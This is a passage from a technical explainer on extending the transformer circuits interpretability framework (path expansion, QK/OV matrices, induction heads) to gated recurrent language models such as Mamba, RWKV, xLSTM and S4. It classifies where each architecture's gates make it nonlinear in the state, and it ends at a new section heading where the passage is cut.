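# A circuits framework for gated recurrent models: can Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM be expanded into paths?

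## What does the transformer circuits framework do, and what makes it work?

The transformer circuits framework rewrites the computation inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, as a sum of terms that a person can inspect one at a time. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) presented it as an early step in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. The paper, from the AI company Anthropic, studied toy models of one or two layers, and researchers now use its notation on much larger ones. Recurrent language models such as Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM carry information from one word to the next differently, so whether the framework works for them depends on which features of the transformer it needs.

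### The residual stream and the attention head

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

In a transformer, an embedding matrix W_E maps each token to a vector, which becomes the initial value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer "reads" the stream by applying a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding a vector. After the last layer, the vector at each position equals the token's embedding plus everything the layers wrote there, and an unembedding matrix W_U maps it to the logits. Because layers change the stream only by addition, one can multiply the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a late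 one to see how much of the early layer's output the late one reads, however many layers lie between them.

Standard transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues studied attention-only transformers, which have no MLP layers. These models predict text poorly, but their equations are short enough to write out in full.

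An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. For a destination position i, a head assigns a weight A_ij to each position j up to and including i, and these weights sum to one. Together they form the attention pattern. The head multiplies each residual vector x_j by a value matrix W_V, averages the results with the weights A_ij, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O:

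h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The attention pattern A mixes positions, while the output-value (OV) matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, acts on each vector separately. The formula therefore has separate factors for where a head reads from (A) and what it copies (W_OV).

The weights come from scores. A query matrix W_Q acts on the destination vector, a key matrix W_K acts on the source vector, and the dot product of the two results is the score. Written in one step, up to a constant scaling:

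s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, with W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

A softmax over the source positions then turns the scores into the weights A_ij. Queries, keys and values drop out of both formulas, leaving only the two matrix products. Neel Nanda, one of the framework's developers, explains why in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*: doubling one factor and halving the other leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so the coordinates of the vector between them have no meaning of their own.

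### One layer, written as paths

Take a model with a single attention layer, and let t_j be the token at position j, encoded as a vector with a one in that token's slot and zeros elsewhere. The residual stream after the layer is the embedding plus the output of every head. Multiplying by W_U and distributing over the sum gives the path expansion:

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

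Each term follows one route from an input token to the output. The direct path, W_U W_E, bypasses the heads and depends only on the current token, so at best it encodes which token tends to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each head adds one term. The matrix in brackets is a table, with a row and a column for each vocabulary item, of how much each source token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token if the head attends to it. The attention scores expand in the same way into a second table, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, which lists how strongly each destination token attends to each source token.

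Elhage and colleagues could use these two tables to read behaviour directly from the weights. A one-layer model stores patterns of the form "A … B, then C", which they call skip-trigrams. For example, when "keep" appears earlier and "in" is the current token, the logit of "mind" goes up. Most heads copied tokens. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads had OV tables with mainly positive eigenvalues, a rough sign that attending to a token makes the same token more likely to come next.

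The factored form also predicts errors. A head's effect on a skip-trigram is the product of two functions, one of the source and destination tokens and one of the source and output tokens. A head that raises the logits for both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise them for "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports many such cases in the weights. This is good evidence that the expansion captures something real about the model, since few people would have guessed these errors without looking inside it.

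The tables are readable but large. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, where nothing about the algorithm is mysterious but nobody can hold the whole thing in mind.

### Two layers and the induction head

A second layer reads a stream to which the first has already written, so the expansion gains terms that pass through two heads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show the bare algebra with one head per layer and the attention patterns left out. The input can skip both heads, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four terms. With many heads, and with the patterns restored, the terms for a first-layer head h followed by a second-layer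 head g are

Σ_g Σ_h Σ_j (A^g A^h)_ij (W_U W_OV^g W_OV^h W_E) t_j

The two attention patterns multiply into a new pattern, and the two OV matrices multiply into a new OV matrix. The pair of heads behaves like an extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head. With 12 heads in each of the two layers, the logits are a sum of 169 terms: the direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads.

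The logits are only half of the story, because the second layer's attention scores also depend on what the first layer wrote. Let e_i be the embedding at position i and o^h_i the output of first-layer head h there. A second-layer head's score is then

s_ij = (e_i + Σ_h o^h_i)ᵀ W_QK (e_j + Σ_h o^h_j)

and multiplying out the brackets gives another 169 terms for each second-layer head. Composition is the general name for one layer's output serving as input to a later one, and its variety depends on which of the later head's inputs receives the earlier output.

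In query composition, earlier output changes the query at the destination position. In the glossary's example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in", an earlier component can record the word "located" at the final position, so that the query there matches places. In key composition, earlier output changes the key at a source position, and so which queries match it. In value composition, earlier output changes the information a head carries from the positions it attends to, such as "is in Paris" computed at the token "Tower". Value composition produces the virtual heads in the expansion of the logits. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) uses these categories to choose which connections to cut in a two-layer model trained to work out who receives something in a sentence.

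The best-known product of composition is the induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. Two heads cooperate to predict "Potter":

1. At the position of "Potter", a first-layer head attends to the token just before and writes into the stream, in effect, "the previous token was Harry".
2. At the second "Harry", a second-layer head forms a query from the present token. Its QK matrix matches that query against the note from step 1, so the head attends to "Potter".
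3. The second head's OV matrix copies the token it attends to and raises the logit of "Potter".

Key composition links the two heads. A one-layer model cannot do this, because its attention scores depend only on embeddings and positions, and the embedding of "Potter" contains no information about the word before it.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account of induction heads in two ways. They fed the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, so that ordinary statistics of language could not help, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy. They also computed the key-composition term from the weights and found that its eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive, as a matching operation requires. A software error affected one figure in the original paper and hid some of the composition in the model. The corrected figure still shows the link to the previous-token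 head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The virtual heads, which are paths through two attention heads in a row, mattered much less, making only a small difference to the loss, the measure of prediction error. Elhage and colleagues measured this by recording all attention patterns, running the model again with those patterns forced, and restricting how many heads a path could pass through. They suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models, where their number also grows quickly with depth. Little work has explored this question. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which breaks the weight matrices of a small transformer into simpler components, leaves interactions of this kind across attention layers for later.

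### Three properties that carry the method

Nothing in the derivation above depends on language, and little of it depends on attention as such. It uses three facts about the architecture:

1. Every layer adds its output to a shared residual stream.
2. Once the attention pattern is known, a head's output is linear in the vectors it reads.
3. Before the softmax, the score between two positions is bilinear in their residual vectors, meaning that it is linear in each vector while the other stays fixed.

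Each layer adds its output to a shared stream, so the stream is a sum that can be expanded. An attention head is linear in the values, so a later head acts on each part of that sum separately. If the stream is a + b, the head's output is its output for a plus its output for b. An MLP layer lacks this property because it applies a nonlinear activation function. Its response to a + b is generally not the sum of its responses to a and b, so a path cannot run through it as a product of matrices. Without linearity, one can still draw every route through the network, but the output is no longer the sum of what the routes carry.

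Attention scores can also be split into parts, because they are bilinear. Each score is a sum of terms that pair one contribution from the destination with one from the source, which is why query and key composition have exact formulas. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) base their method on this in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They decompose the residual stream at both positions into features, which are directions that stand for recognisable properties of the text, and list the pairs of features that contributed most to a score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) relies on the narrower fact that scores are linear in the query, and its method can also measure how much of a score the features leave unexplained.

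These properties can vary somewhat without breaking the framework. Many current transformers encode position with rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. The attention score then depends on the distance between the two tokens as well as on their content. Kamath and colleagues point out that this distance is not in the residual stream. For any one distance, though, the score is still bilinear, with a QK matrix specific to that distance. *RoVE* (2026) also rotates the values, which makes the OV matrix depend on distance too, and recovers an expansion by splitting the attention pattern into one piece per distance. The algebra still works when a path is multiplied by a fixed function of position, but a multiplier that depends on the text is harder to handle.

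### What the transformer expansion already holds fixed

In transformers, the attention pattern is such a multiplier. The model computes the weights A_ij in the path expansion from the same tokens t_j that they multiply, and the softmax makes each weight depend on the scores of all the other source positions. The expansion is exact for any given input, but its coefficients change with the input, so the logits of an attention-only transformer are not a linear function of its tokens.

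Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. The first records every attention pattern, and the second uses those recorded patterns instead of computing new ones. This thought experiment has become a standard technique. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the path expansion describes that function completely. The framework treats the QK matrices, which produced the patterns, separately.

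Freezing the attention weights leaves out how they change with the input. Suppose a head gives weight 0.9 to one source token and 0.1 to another, and someone replaces the first token. The frozen expansion predicts an output of 0.9 times the new token's value plus 0.1 times the second token's value. But in the real model the new token may match the query badly and get a weight of only 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the second token. The frozen expansion therefore describes correctly how the original output was produced, but it can mispredict the output after a change. It also differs from the model's derivative, which includes a term for the shift in the weights.

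How much this matters depends on the behaviour being studied. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They froze the attention patterns, replaced the MLP layers with more interpretable components, and drew graphs of the linear effects between features. When a text mentions an Aunt Sally and ends on a second "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows a strong edge from the first "Sally" to that prediction. As Kamath and colleagues remark, this explains almost nothing, because the interesting part is why the model attended to "Sally".

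Their decomposition of the scores fills much of the gap. The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general search for names with a more specific search for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key side of a selected 3 to 10 percent of heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunts' names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They hypothesize that in the unfrozen model, later heads start attending where the altered heads have stopped. If so, freezing simplifies the analysis but also removes a compensation that occurs in the real network. Their method also stops at the scores and does not automatically account for the softmax, which makes the weight on each source position depend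 on the scores of the others.

### What the framework left out, and what its developers claimed

The framework's largest omission is the MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Elhage and colleagues call this a major weakness of their work. They add that they could explain less than the remaining third of a model, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers. Later work has partly addressed this by replacing MLP layers with components that are easier to expand, such as bilinear layers.

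Normalisation is a subtler omission. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, it usually applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Only the division is nonlinear. Ferrando and colleagues treat the standard deviation as given, which makes the whole step a linear map plus a constant, and the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb that map. This leaves one number per position, which multiplies every path through the layer. Because a single number commutes with matrices, it can move to the front of the term and act as a weight on the path. The sizes of paths through different sets of layers are then no longer easy to compare. Here too, the expansion treats a quantity that the model computes from its input as a constant.

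Elhage and colleagues describe the framework as a very preliminary step, meant to give later work a starting point. They do not present the mathematics as new, and they credit earlier researchers with deriving the same path structure for a different purpose. They do claim that expanding small attention-only models into paths makes them intelligible, and that the same method will work on parts of larger models.

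The second claim has held up reasonably well. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) still analyse heads of Claude 3.5 Haiku by their QK and OV parts. One is an induction head that works on rhyme. From the word "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream". Its QK part matches the vowel sound, and its OV part copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would copy a word. But they also found a head with three unrelated jobs: joining the pieces of split words, joining the two halves of a year, and linking one line break to the previous one. A term in the expansion belongs to one head, so it may cover several mechanisms.

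### Recurrent networks, states and gates

A recurrent network reads text one token at a time and keeps a state, a vector or matrix of fixed size that it updates at each step. An attention head can read the vector at any earlier position, but a recurrent layer has only its state, so any information it will need from a token must be stored there when the token arrives and kept through each update until it is used.

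Gates control this traffic. A gate is a number or vector, computed afresh at each step, that multiplies another signal. Zattra, Baggio and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Gate Look?*, study a family of small recurrent models whose simplest member has a single number s as its state:

s_k = (1 − δ_k) s_{k−1} + δ_k u_k

Here u_k is the input at step k and δ_k is a gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 0 preserves the old state and blocks the input, and a gate near 1 replaces the state with the input.

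Whether the update is linear in the state depends on the gate's inputs. If δ_k depends only on the present input, then for a given text all the gates are known numbers and each update is a linear function of the old state plus a constant. If δ_k also depends on s_{k−1}, the state enters the formula both directly and through its own multiplier, so the update is no longer linear in the state. The gates of older recurrent networks such as the LSTM and the GRU typically depend on both the input and the previous state. Zattra and colleagues use the task that induction heads perform to prove that this choice affects what a network can compute. A one-number state whose gate depends on the state can solve the task for any vocabulary and any length of text. If the gate depends only on the input, a one-number state that is stable, meaning that old contents fade, fails on some tasks with only three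 vocabulary items and five tokens.

Gates complicate path expansion more than layer normalisation does. A gate that multiplies each coordinate of a vector by a different number does not in general commute with the matrices around it, so it stays in the middle of the path. It also acts at every step, so a token's contribution may pass through hundreds of gates before it reaches the current step.

The three properties can still serve as a test for a recurrent layer. The layer must add its output to a residual stream. Once the gates are known, that output must be linear in what past tokens wrote into the state. The strength of a past token's influence on the current one must also split into pairs of contributions from the two positions, even though every token in between may have changed it. How many of these conditions Mamba, RWKV, xLSTM and their relatives meet depends on where each model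 places its gates and what the gates take as input.

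## Where do Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM stop being linear?

Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are language models that replace attention with a recurrent layer. All of them contain nonlinear functions, but for path expansion, where those functions act matters more than how many there are. A nonlinearity can act on a token's vector before it enters the state, on the multiplier applied to the old state, or on what the layer reads out. Most current layers compute their gates from the incoming token alone, so each update is linear in the old state. One of xLSTM's two cells also feeds its own previous output into its gates, so its update is not linear in the state.

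### A common notation

Let x_t be the residual stream vector at token t, after the normalisation that precedes the layer. The layer turns x_t into a query q_t, a key k_t and a value v_t, as attention does. Its state S_t is a matrix with a row for each value coordinate and a column for each key coordinate. The simplest such layer, linear attention, adds one product per token and reads with the query:

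S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, y_t = S_t q_t

Reading returns every stored value, weighted by the dot product of its key with the present query. Nothing ever leaves this state. As Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out, stored pairs inevitably collide once the text has more tokens than the key has dimensions. Later designs therefore multiply the old state by a matrix M_t:

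S_t = S_{t−1} M_t + v_t k_tᵀ

This update is affine in the state, meaning it is a linear function of the old state plus a term that does not depend on the old state. *SANE* (2026), a paper on the stability of recurrent models on extremely long texts, writes the newest RWKV in this form. The architectures below differ mainly in M_t and in what determines it.

### Mamba and its step size

Mamba descends from S4, a state space model, which is a recurrent layer derived from a linear differential equation. S4 treats each coordinate u of its input separately and gives it a small state vector s:

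s_t = A s_{t−1} + B u_t, y_t = C s_t

The matrices A, B and C are the same at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, made B, C and the step size Δ depend on the input. In the common notation, B_t is the key, C_t is the query, and the signal entering the recurrence is the value. The state entry for value coordinate c and key coordinate n then follows

S_t[c,n] = exp(Δ_t[c] A[c,n]) S_{t−1}[c,n] + Δ_t[c] v_t[c] k_t[n]

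Here A is a learned table of negative numbers that does not change with the text. The step size is a softplus, log(1 + e^z), of a linear function z of the input, so it is always positive. A larger step size shrinks the old state more and writes the new token more strongly.

Gu and Dao prove that this mechanism includes the classical gate as a special case. When the state is a single number, A = −1 and the key is fixed at 1, the update becomes the one-number model of Zattra and colleagues, and its gate is a sigmoid (a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) of a linear function of the input.

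The theorem relies on the formula in the paper, though, and the released code differs. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the implementations of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 use the simpler approximation written above, in which Δ_t itself multiplies the write. In the one-number case with z = 0, both versions keep half of the old state, but the theorem's formula writes 0.5 of the input, while the code writes softplus(0), or about 0.69. Anyone who reads circuits from a released model's weights needs the code's version.

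The Mamba block adds two nonlinearities around the recurrence. Before the recurrence, a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and the block applies a SiLU activation, z · sigmoid(z), to the mixture. The value, key, query and step size all come from this activated signal. After the recurrence, the block multiplies the recurrence's output elementwise by an output gate, which is the SiLU of a separate projection of x_t.

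The input activation is harder to handle in a path expansion than the output gate, because it changes the content that the layer stores, whereas a gate computed elsewhere only scales that content. Since SiLU(z) is z times a sigmoid of z, one can also describe the activation as a gate that a signal applies to itself. The recurrence does not require this activation. *Transformers to SSMs* (2024), which trains Mamba-style models to imitate transformers, drops it from its variant of Mamba-2.

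Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, replaces the table A by one number per head:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} + Δ_t v_t k_tᵀ, α_t = exp(Δ_t A)

In Mamba-2, all entries of a head's state decay at the same rate. Dao and Gu made this change to speed up training, though it makes the model somewhat less expressive. The change also simplifies the algebra, because a single number commutes with every matrix on a path, unlike Mamba-1's table of decay rates.

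### What Mamba-3 changes

In Mamba-3, the update also includes the previous token's key and value, and it rotates the state:

S_t = (α_t S_{t−1} + β_t v_{t−1} k_{t−1}ᵀ) R_tᵀ + γ_t v_t k_tᵀ

A new number λ_t between 0 and 1, which depends on the input, divides the write between the two tokens, with γ_t = λ_t Δ_t and β_t = (1 − λ_t) Δ_t α_t. Setting λ_t to 1 and removing the rotation gives Mamba-2. The matrix R_t rotates pairs of key coordinates by angles that depend on the input, whereas the angles in transformers' rotary embeddings depend only on position.

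The rotation lets the layer count in cycles. To track whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the state can turn half a circle each time the layer reads a one. A positive decay can't turn the state because it only shrinks it. On arithmetic tasks of this kind, Lahoti and colleagues found that Mamba-2, and Mamba-3 without its rotation, did no better than random guessing, while the full Mamba-3 solved them almost perfectly.

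The extra term, together with learned biases on the keys and queries, also lets Mamba-3 omit the short convolution. An optional variant writes a sum of several value-key products at each step instead of a single product. None of these changes makes a coefficient depend on the state, so Mamba-3 is still linear in the state.

### RWKV and the delta rule

RWKV has moved from fixed to input-dependent decay over its versions, as a comparison by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*, sets out. RWKV-4 keeps two vectors and multiplies both by the same learned constants at every step:

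s_t = e^{−w} ⊙ s_{t−1} + e^{k_t} ⊙ v_t, n_t = e^{−w} ⊙ n_{t−1} + e^{k_t}

The symbol ⊙ stands for elementwise multiplication. The layer reads out essentially the ratio of s_t to n_t, which is a weighted average of past values. Gu and Dao describe the mechanism as a ratio of two time-invariant state space models. The ratio is nonlinear in the keys, but n_t contains no values, so the output is still linear in the values.

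RWKV-5 has a matrix state with a fixed decay w for each key coordinate, and RWKV-6 makes that decay a function of the input:

S_t = S_{t−1} diag(w_t) + v_t k_tᵀ

Decay fades whole columns of the state and cannot remove only the value stored under one key. The delta rule can. It computes what the state currently returns for the new key, S_{t−1} k_t, and replaces a fraction β_t of it with the new value:

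S_t = S_{t−1} − β_t (S_{t−1} k_t) k_tᵀ + β_t v_t k_tᵀ = S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

If the key has length 1 and β_t = 1, the new state returns exactly v_t when queried with that key, and its outputs for queries orthogonal to the key do not change.

The old state helps determine what the delta rule erases, which resembles the feedback in an older recurrent network. But k_t and β_t both come from the input, so doubling the old state also doubles the amount subtracted from it. The right-hand side of the equation shows this, since the old state appears once, multiplied by a matrix that depends only on the tokens.

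Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues introduced, adds a Mamba-2-style decay:

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The Gated DeltaNet retrieval tests show that decay loses information the model should keep, but that without decay the state fills with irrelevant material. When models with 1.3 billion parameters had to recall a passkey from 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, the delta rule alone reached 98.8 percent accuracy, Gated DeltaNet 91.8 and Mamba-2 only 30.4. With a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of real essays, the delta rule alone fell to 18.6 percent, against 56.2 for Mamba-2 and 92.2 for Gated DeltaNet.

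RWKV-7 generalises the same rule:

S_t = S_{t−1} (diag(w_t) − κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ

It erases with one key, κ_t, scaled to length 1, and writes with another, k_t. The vector a_t sets a separate erasure rate for each key coordinate. The decay w_t comes from a small network with a tanh, followed by a sigmoid and then an exponential, all of which are nonlinear. These keep each entry of w_t between about 0.55 and 1, so decay alone removes at most about 45 percent of a coordinate in one step.

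RWKV-7 has a token shift in place of a short convolution. The shift blends each vector with the previous one in fixed proportions, so it is linear. But RWKV-7 gates the values. Every layer after the first mixes its own value with the one the first layer computed for the same token, in proportions that depend on the input.

### xLSTM's two cells

Beck, Pöppel and colleagues (2024), in *xLSTM*, extended the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, with two new memory cells. The mLSTM has a matrix state:

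S_t = f_t S_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ, n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t k_t

y_t = o_t ⊙ Norm(S_t q_t / max(|n_tᵀ q_t|, 1))

The forget gate f_t is the decay, the input gate i_t scales the write, and o_t is the output gate. In the version that *xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025) scales to seven billion parameters, f_t and o_t are sigmoids and i_t is an exponential, each applied to a function of x_t alone. The paper's formal definition lists the cell's previous output as an argument, but none of the update equations contains it. Apart from the normaliser n_t, the update has the same form as Mamba-2's.

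The running maximum and the denominator in the mLSTM do not make the state nonlinear, though both can look like they do. The code tracks a running maximum of the gate exponents so that the exponentials do not overflow. This maximum depends only on the inputs and cancels from the output. The denominator uses n_t, which accumulates keys and gates but no values, so the ratio is linear in the values once the gates, keys and queries are known. The denominator is also a single positive number per head, so the Norm step that follows cancels it, apart from the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero.

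The sLSTM keeps a vector state c_t, and its update looks just as harmless:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ z_t, n_t = f_t ⊙ n_{t−1} + i_t, h_t = o_t ⊙ c_t / n_t

z_t = tanh(W_z x_t + R_z h_{t−1} + b_z)

The sLSTM is nonlinear in its state because the term R_z h_{t−1} feeds the cell's previous output into the new content z_t. The three gates contain similar terms with their own matrices R, so the old state influences its own multiplier, as in the original LSTM. If every R were zero, the sLSTM would be linear in its state, like the mLSTM.

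Beck and colleagues (2024) call these connections memory mixing and keep them because they help with tasks that require tracking a changing situation. However, the connections prevent the sLSTM from processing all tokens of a training text in parallel.

Whether xLSTM is linear in its state therefore depends on which blocks the model uses. An xLSTM[7:1] model has seven mLSTM blocks for every sLSTM block, so a 48-block version has 42 mLSTM and 6 sLSTM blocks. The seven-billion-parameter model has 32 blocks, all mLSTM.

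### Three classes of recurrent layer

The equations fall into three classes, according to what determines the multiplier on the old state:

- **Time-invariant:** the multiplier is the same at every step, whatever the text.
- **Input-gated but linear in the state:** the multiplier changes from token to token, but the layer's input alone determines it.
- **Nonlinear in the state:** the old state also influences its own multiplier, or enters the write through a nonlinear function.

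The table lists each nonlinearity and, after the colon, what it depends on. If a layer has a short convolution or a token shift, "input" includes the preceding few tokens. The S4 row covers only the recurrence, not the block around it.

| Layer | Decay | Write gate | Activation or gate before the state | Normaliser | Output gate | Feedback from the previous state | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
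| S4 | fixed | fixed | none | none | none | none | time-invariant |
| RWKV-4 | fixed | exponential of the key: input | none | sum of exponentials: past keys | sigmoid: input | none | time-invariant |
| RWKV-5 | fixed | none | none | group norm on the read-out: state | SiLU: input | none | time-invariant |
| RWKV-6 | exponential: input | none | variable token shift: input | group norm on the read-out: state | SiLU: input | none | input-gated |
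| RWKV-7 | exponential of a sigmoid: input | erasure rate a_t, also scales the written key: input | blend with the first layer's value: input | unit-length erasing key: input; layer norm on the read-out: state | low-rank network with a sigmoid: input | linear, through the delta rule | input-gated |
| Mamba-1 | exponential of the step size: input | step size: input | SiLU after the convolution: input | optional layer norm: state | SiLU: input | none | input-gated |
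| Mamba-2 | exponential of the step size: input | step size: input | SiLU after the convolution: input | RMS norm after the output gate: state and input | SiLU: input | none | input-gated |
| Mamba-3 | exponential of the step size, with rotation: input | step size and λ_t: input | no short convolution | RMS norm on keys and queries: input; on the output in hybrids: state | present: input | none | input-gated |
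| Gated DeltaNet | exponential of the step size: input | β_t: input | SiLU after the convolution: input | unit-length keys and queries: input; norm on the read-out: state | SiLU: input | linear, through the delta rule | input-gated |
| mLSTM (xLSTM 7B) | sigmoid: input | exponential: input | none | denominator: gates, keys and query; norm on the read-out: state | sigmoid: input | none | input-gated |
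| sLSTM | sigmoid or exponential: input and previous output | exponential: input and previous output | tanh: input and previous output | n_t and group norm: state | sigmoid: input and previous output | nonlinear | nonlinear in the state |

Time-invariant models are not all linear in their input. S4 is linear because its decay, write and read are all fixed. RWKV-5 also has a fixed decay, but it is not linear because it multiplies a value by a key and later by a query, and all three depend on the text.

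"Linear in the state" describes only the recurrence. Many of these layers normalise their readout by a factor that depends on the state, so their output is not linear in the state. That output is not fed back into the same layer's state, so the recurrence stays linear. But it does enter the residual stream, from which later layers compute their gates. A network of input-gated layers is therefore linear in its states only one layer at a time, with that layer's input held fixed.

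Researchers moved away from time-invariant layers to improve performance. Gu and Dao tested whether models could copy selected tokens scattered at irregular intervals among irrelevant ones. A plain S4 layer reached 18.3 percent accuracy, and making its parameters input-dependent raised this to 97.0 percent. The fixed S4 layer reached only 56.4 percent when placed inside the full Mamba block, which has an output gate. The gate scales the layer's output at each position but cannot change what the state has stored.

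Most designers avoided gates that depend on the previous hidden state because such gates slow training. Yang and colleagues explain that modern forget gates drop this dependence, which the LSTM had, to allow efficient parallel computation across a text. The linearity that a path expansion can use is thus a by-product of the need to train on graphics processors.

### Recurrent layers in current language models

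Transformers remain the industry standard, as Lahoti and colleagues wrote in March 2026, but recurrent layers have become mainstream in hybrid models, which combine them with attention. They name Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet as layers in recent large hybrids, citing models from NVIDIA, Tencent's Hunyuan team and the Kimi team. These hybrids match pure transformers in quality and run much more efficiently. Both layers are input-gated and linear in the state, so this class matters most for interpreting deployed models.

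Hybrids keep some attention because a fixed-size state is poor at retrieving exact details. Yang and colleagues measured average accuracy on six retrieval tasks and found 37.0 percent for a transformer and 30.6 percent for Gated DeltaNet. Combining Gated DeltaNet with sliding-window attention over 2,000 tokens raised the average to 39.0 percent, and adding Mamba-2 layers raised it to 40.1 percent.

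Combining recurrent layers with attention can change which nonlinearities the recurrent layers need. Lahoti and colleagues could remove the normalisation after the output gate from pure Mamba-3 models, but in hybrids it was crucial for handling texts longer than those seen in training. Attention and recurrent layers in a hybrid add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a single path can pass through a recurrent state and then an attention head.

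## Which recurrent layers can be expanded into paths exactly?

A layer can be expanded into paths without freezing any quantities when its decay, write and read are all constants of the trained model. This is true of S4, two simpler successors called S4D and the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), and any layer that convolves its input with a fixed filter. A stack of such layers, with nothing else between them, is a single linear function of the tokens. Such a function cannot choose what to read by content, so working language models always put something else between the layers.

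### From recurrence to kernel

S4 updates its state by s_t = A s_{t−1} + B u_t and reads it by y_t = C s_t. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, start from an empty state and substitute each step into the next:

s_0 = B u_0

s_1 = A B u_0 + B u_1

s_2 = A² B u_0 + A B u_1 + B u_2

Every step multiplies the whole of the old state by A once more. Reading with C then gives

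y_t = Σ_j K_j u_{t−j}, with K_j = C A^j B

where j runs from 0 to t. The sequence K is the layer's kernel, and K_j is the weight on the input j tokens back, a distance called the lag. The right-hand side is a convolution, so the recurrence and the convolution are two ways to compute the same map. S4 uses the convolution in training, where the whole text is available at once, and the recurrence when it generates text token by token.

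*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) writes a convolution as multiplication by a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Here the entry in row i and column j is K_{i−j}. This matrix takes the place of the attention pattern in the transformer formula, but it is the same for every text.

For a layer that acts on vectors, B and C become matrices, and so does the weight at lag j, G_j = C A^j B. S4 runs a separate small recurrence on each coordinate, so G_j is diagonal. In the LRU, all coordinates share one state, so G_j can be a full matrix.

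### Decaying and oscillating memories

The entries of A mean little by themselves, because the coordinates of the state are arbitrary. For any invertible matrix V, the layer with matrices V⁻¹AV, V⁻¹B and CV computes the same outputs, just as queries and keys in a transformer can be rescaled without effect.

One choice of V makes the state readable. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, point out that almost every matrix becomes diagonal in a suitable basis if complex numbers are allowed. With λ_n for the diagonal entries, the kernel of a single coordinate is

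K_j = Σ_n c_n b_n λ_n^j

Each state dimension is now a separate memory with its own λ = r e^{iθ}. The size r sets how fast the memory fades. With r = 0.5 its weight halves at every token, and with r = 0.99 it halves about every 69 tokens. The angle θ sets how fast the memory oscillates. Complex entries come in pairs whose imaginary parts cancel, so each pair contributes a wave of the form r^j cos(θj + φ). With θ equal to a twelfth of a full turn, the weight peaks every 12 tokens.

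Diagonalising S4 fails in practice. Its initial A is chosen to make the state a good summary of the whole history, but the change of basis that diagonalises this matrix has entries as large as 2^(4N/3), where N is the state size. For N = 64 that is more than 10²⁵, far too large for ordinary floating-point arithmetic to handle accurately. S4D avoids the problem by training a diagonal A from the start, with λ_n = exp(Δ A_n), where the step size Δ is a learned constant. The real part of A_n controls the decay and the imaginary part controls the frequency.

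In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) reached almost the same layer by starting instead from an ordinary recurrent network. Removing the tanh from its state update raised accuracy on ListOps, a test with nested operations on lists of digits, from 43.9 to 50.4 percent. They then made the recurrence diagonal and trained r and θ as separate parameters. The resulting LRU roughly matches S4 on a standard set of long-sequence tasks. On the longest of these, with about 16,000 steps, the model learned nothing until they restricted the initial angles to a narrow range near zero.

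### How stacked layers compose

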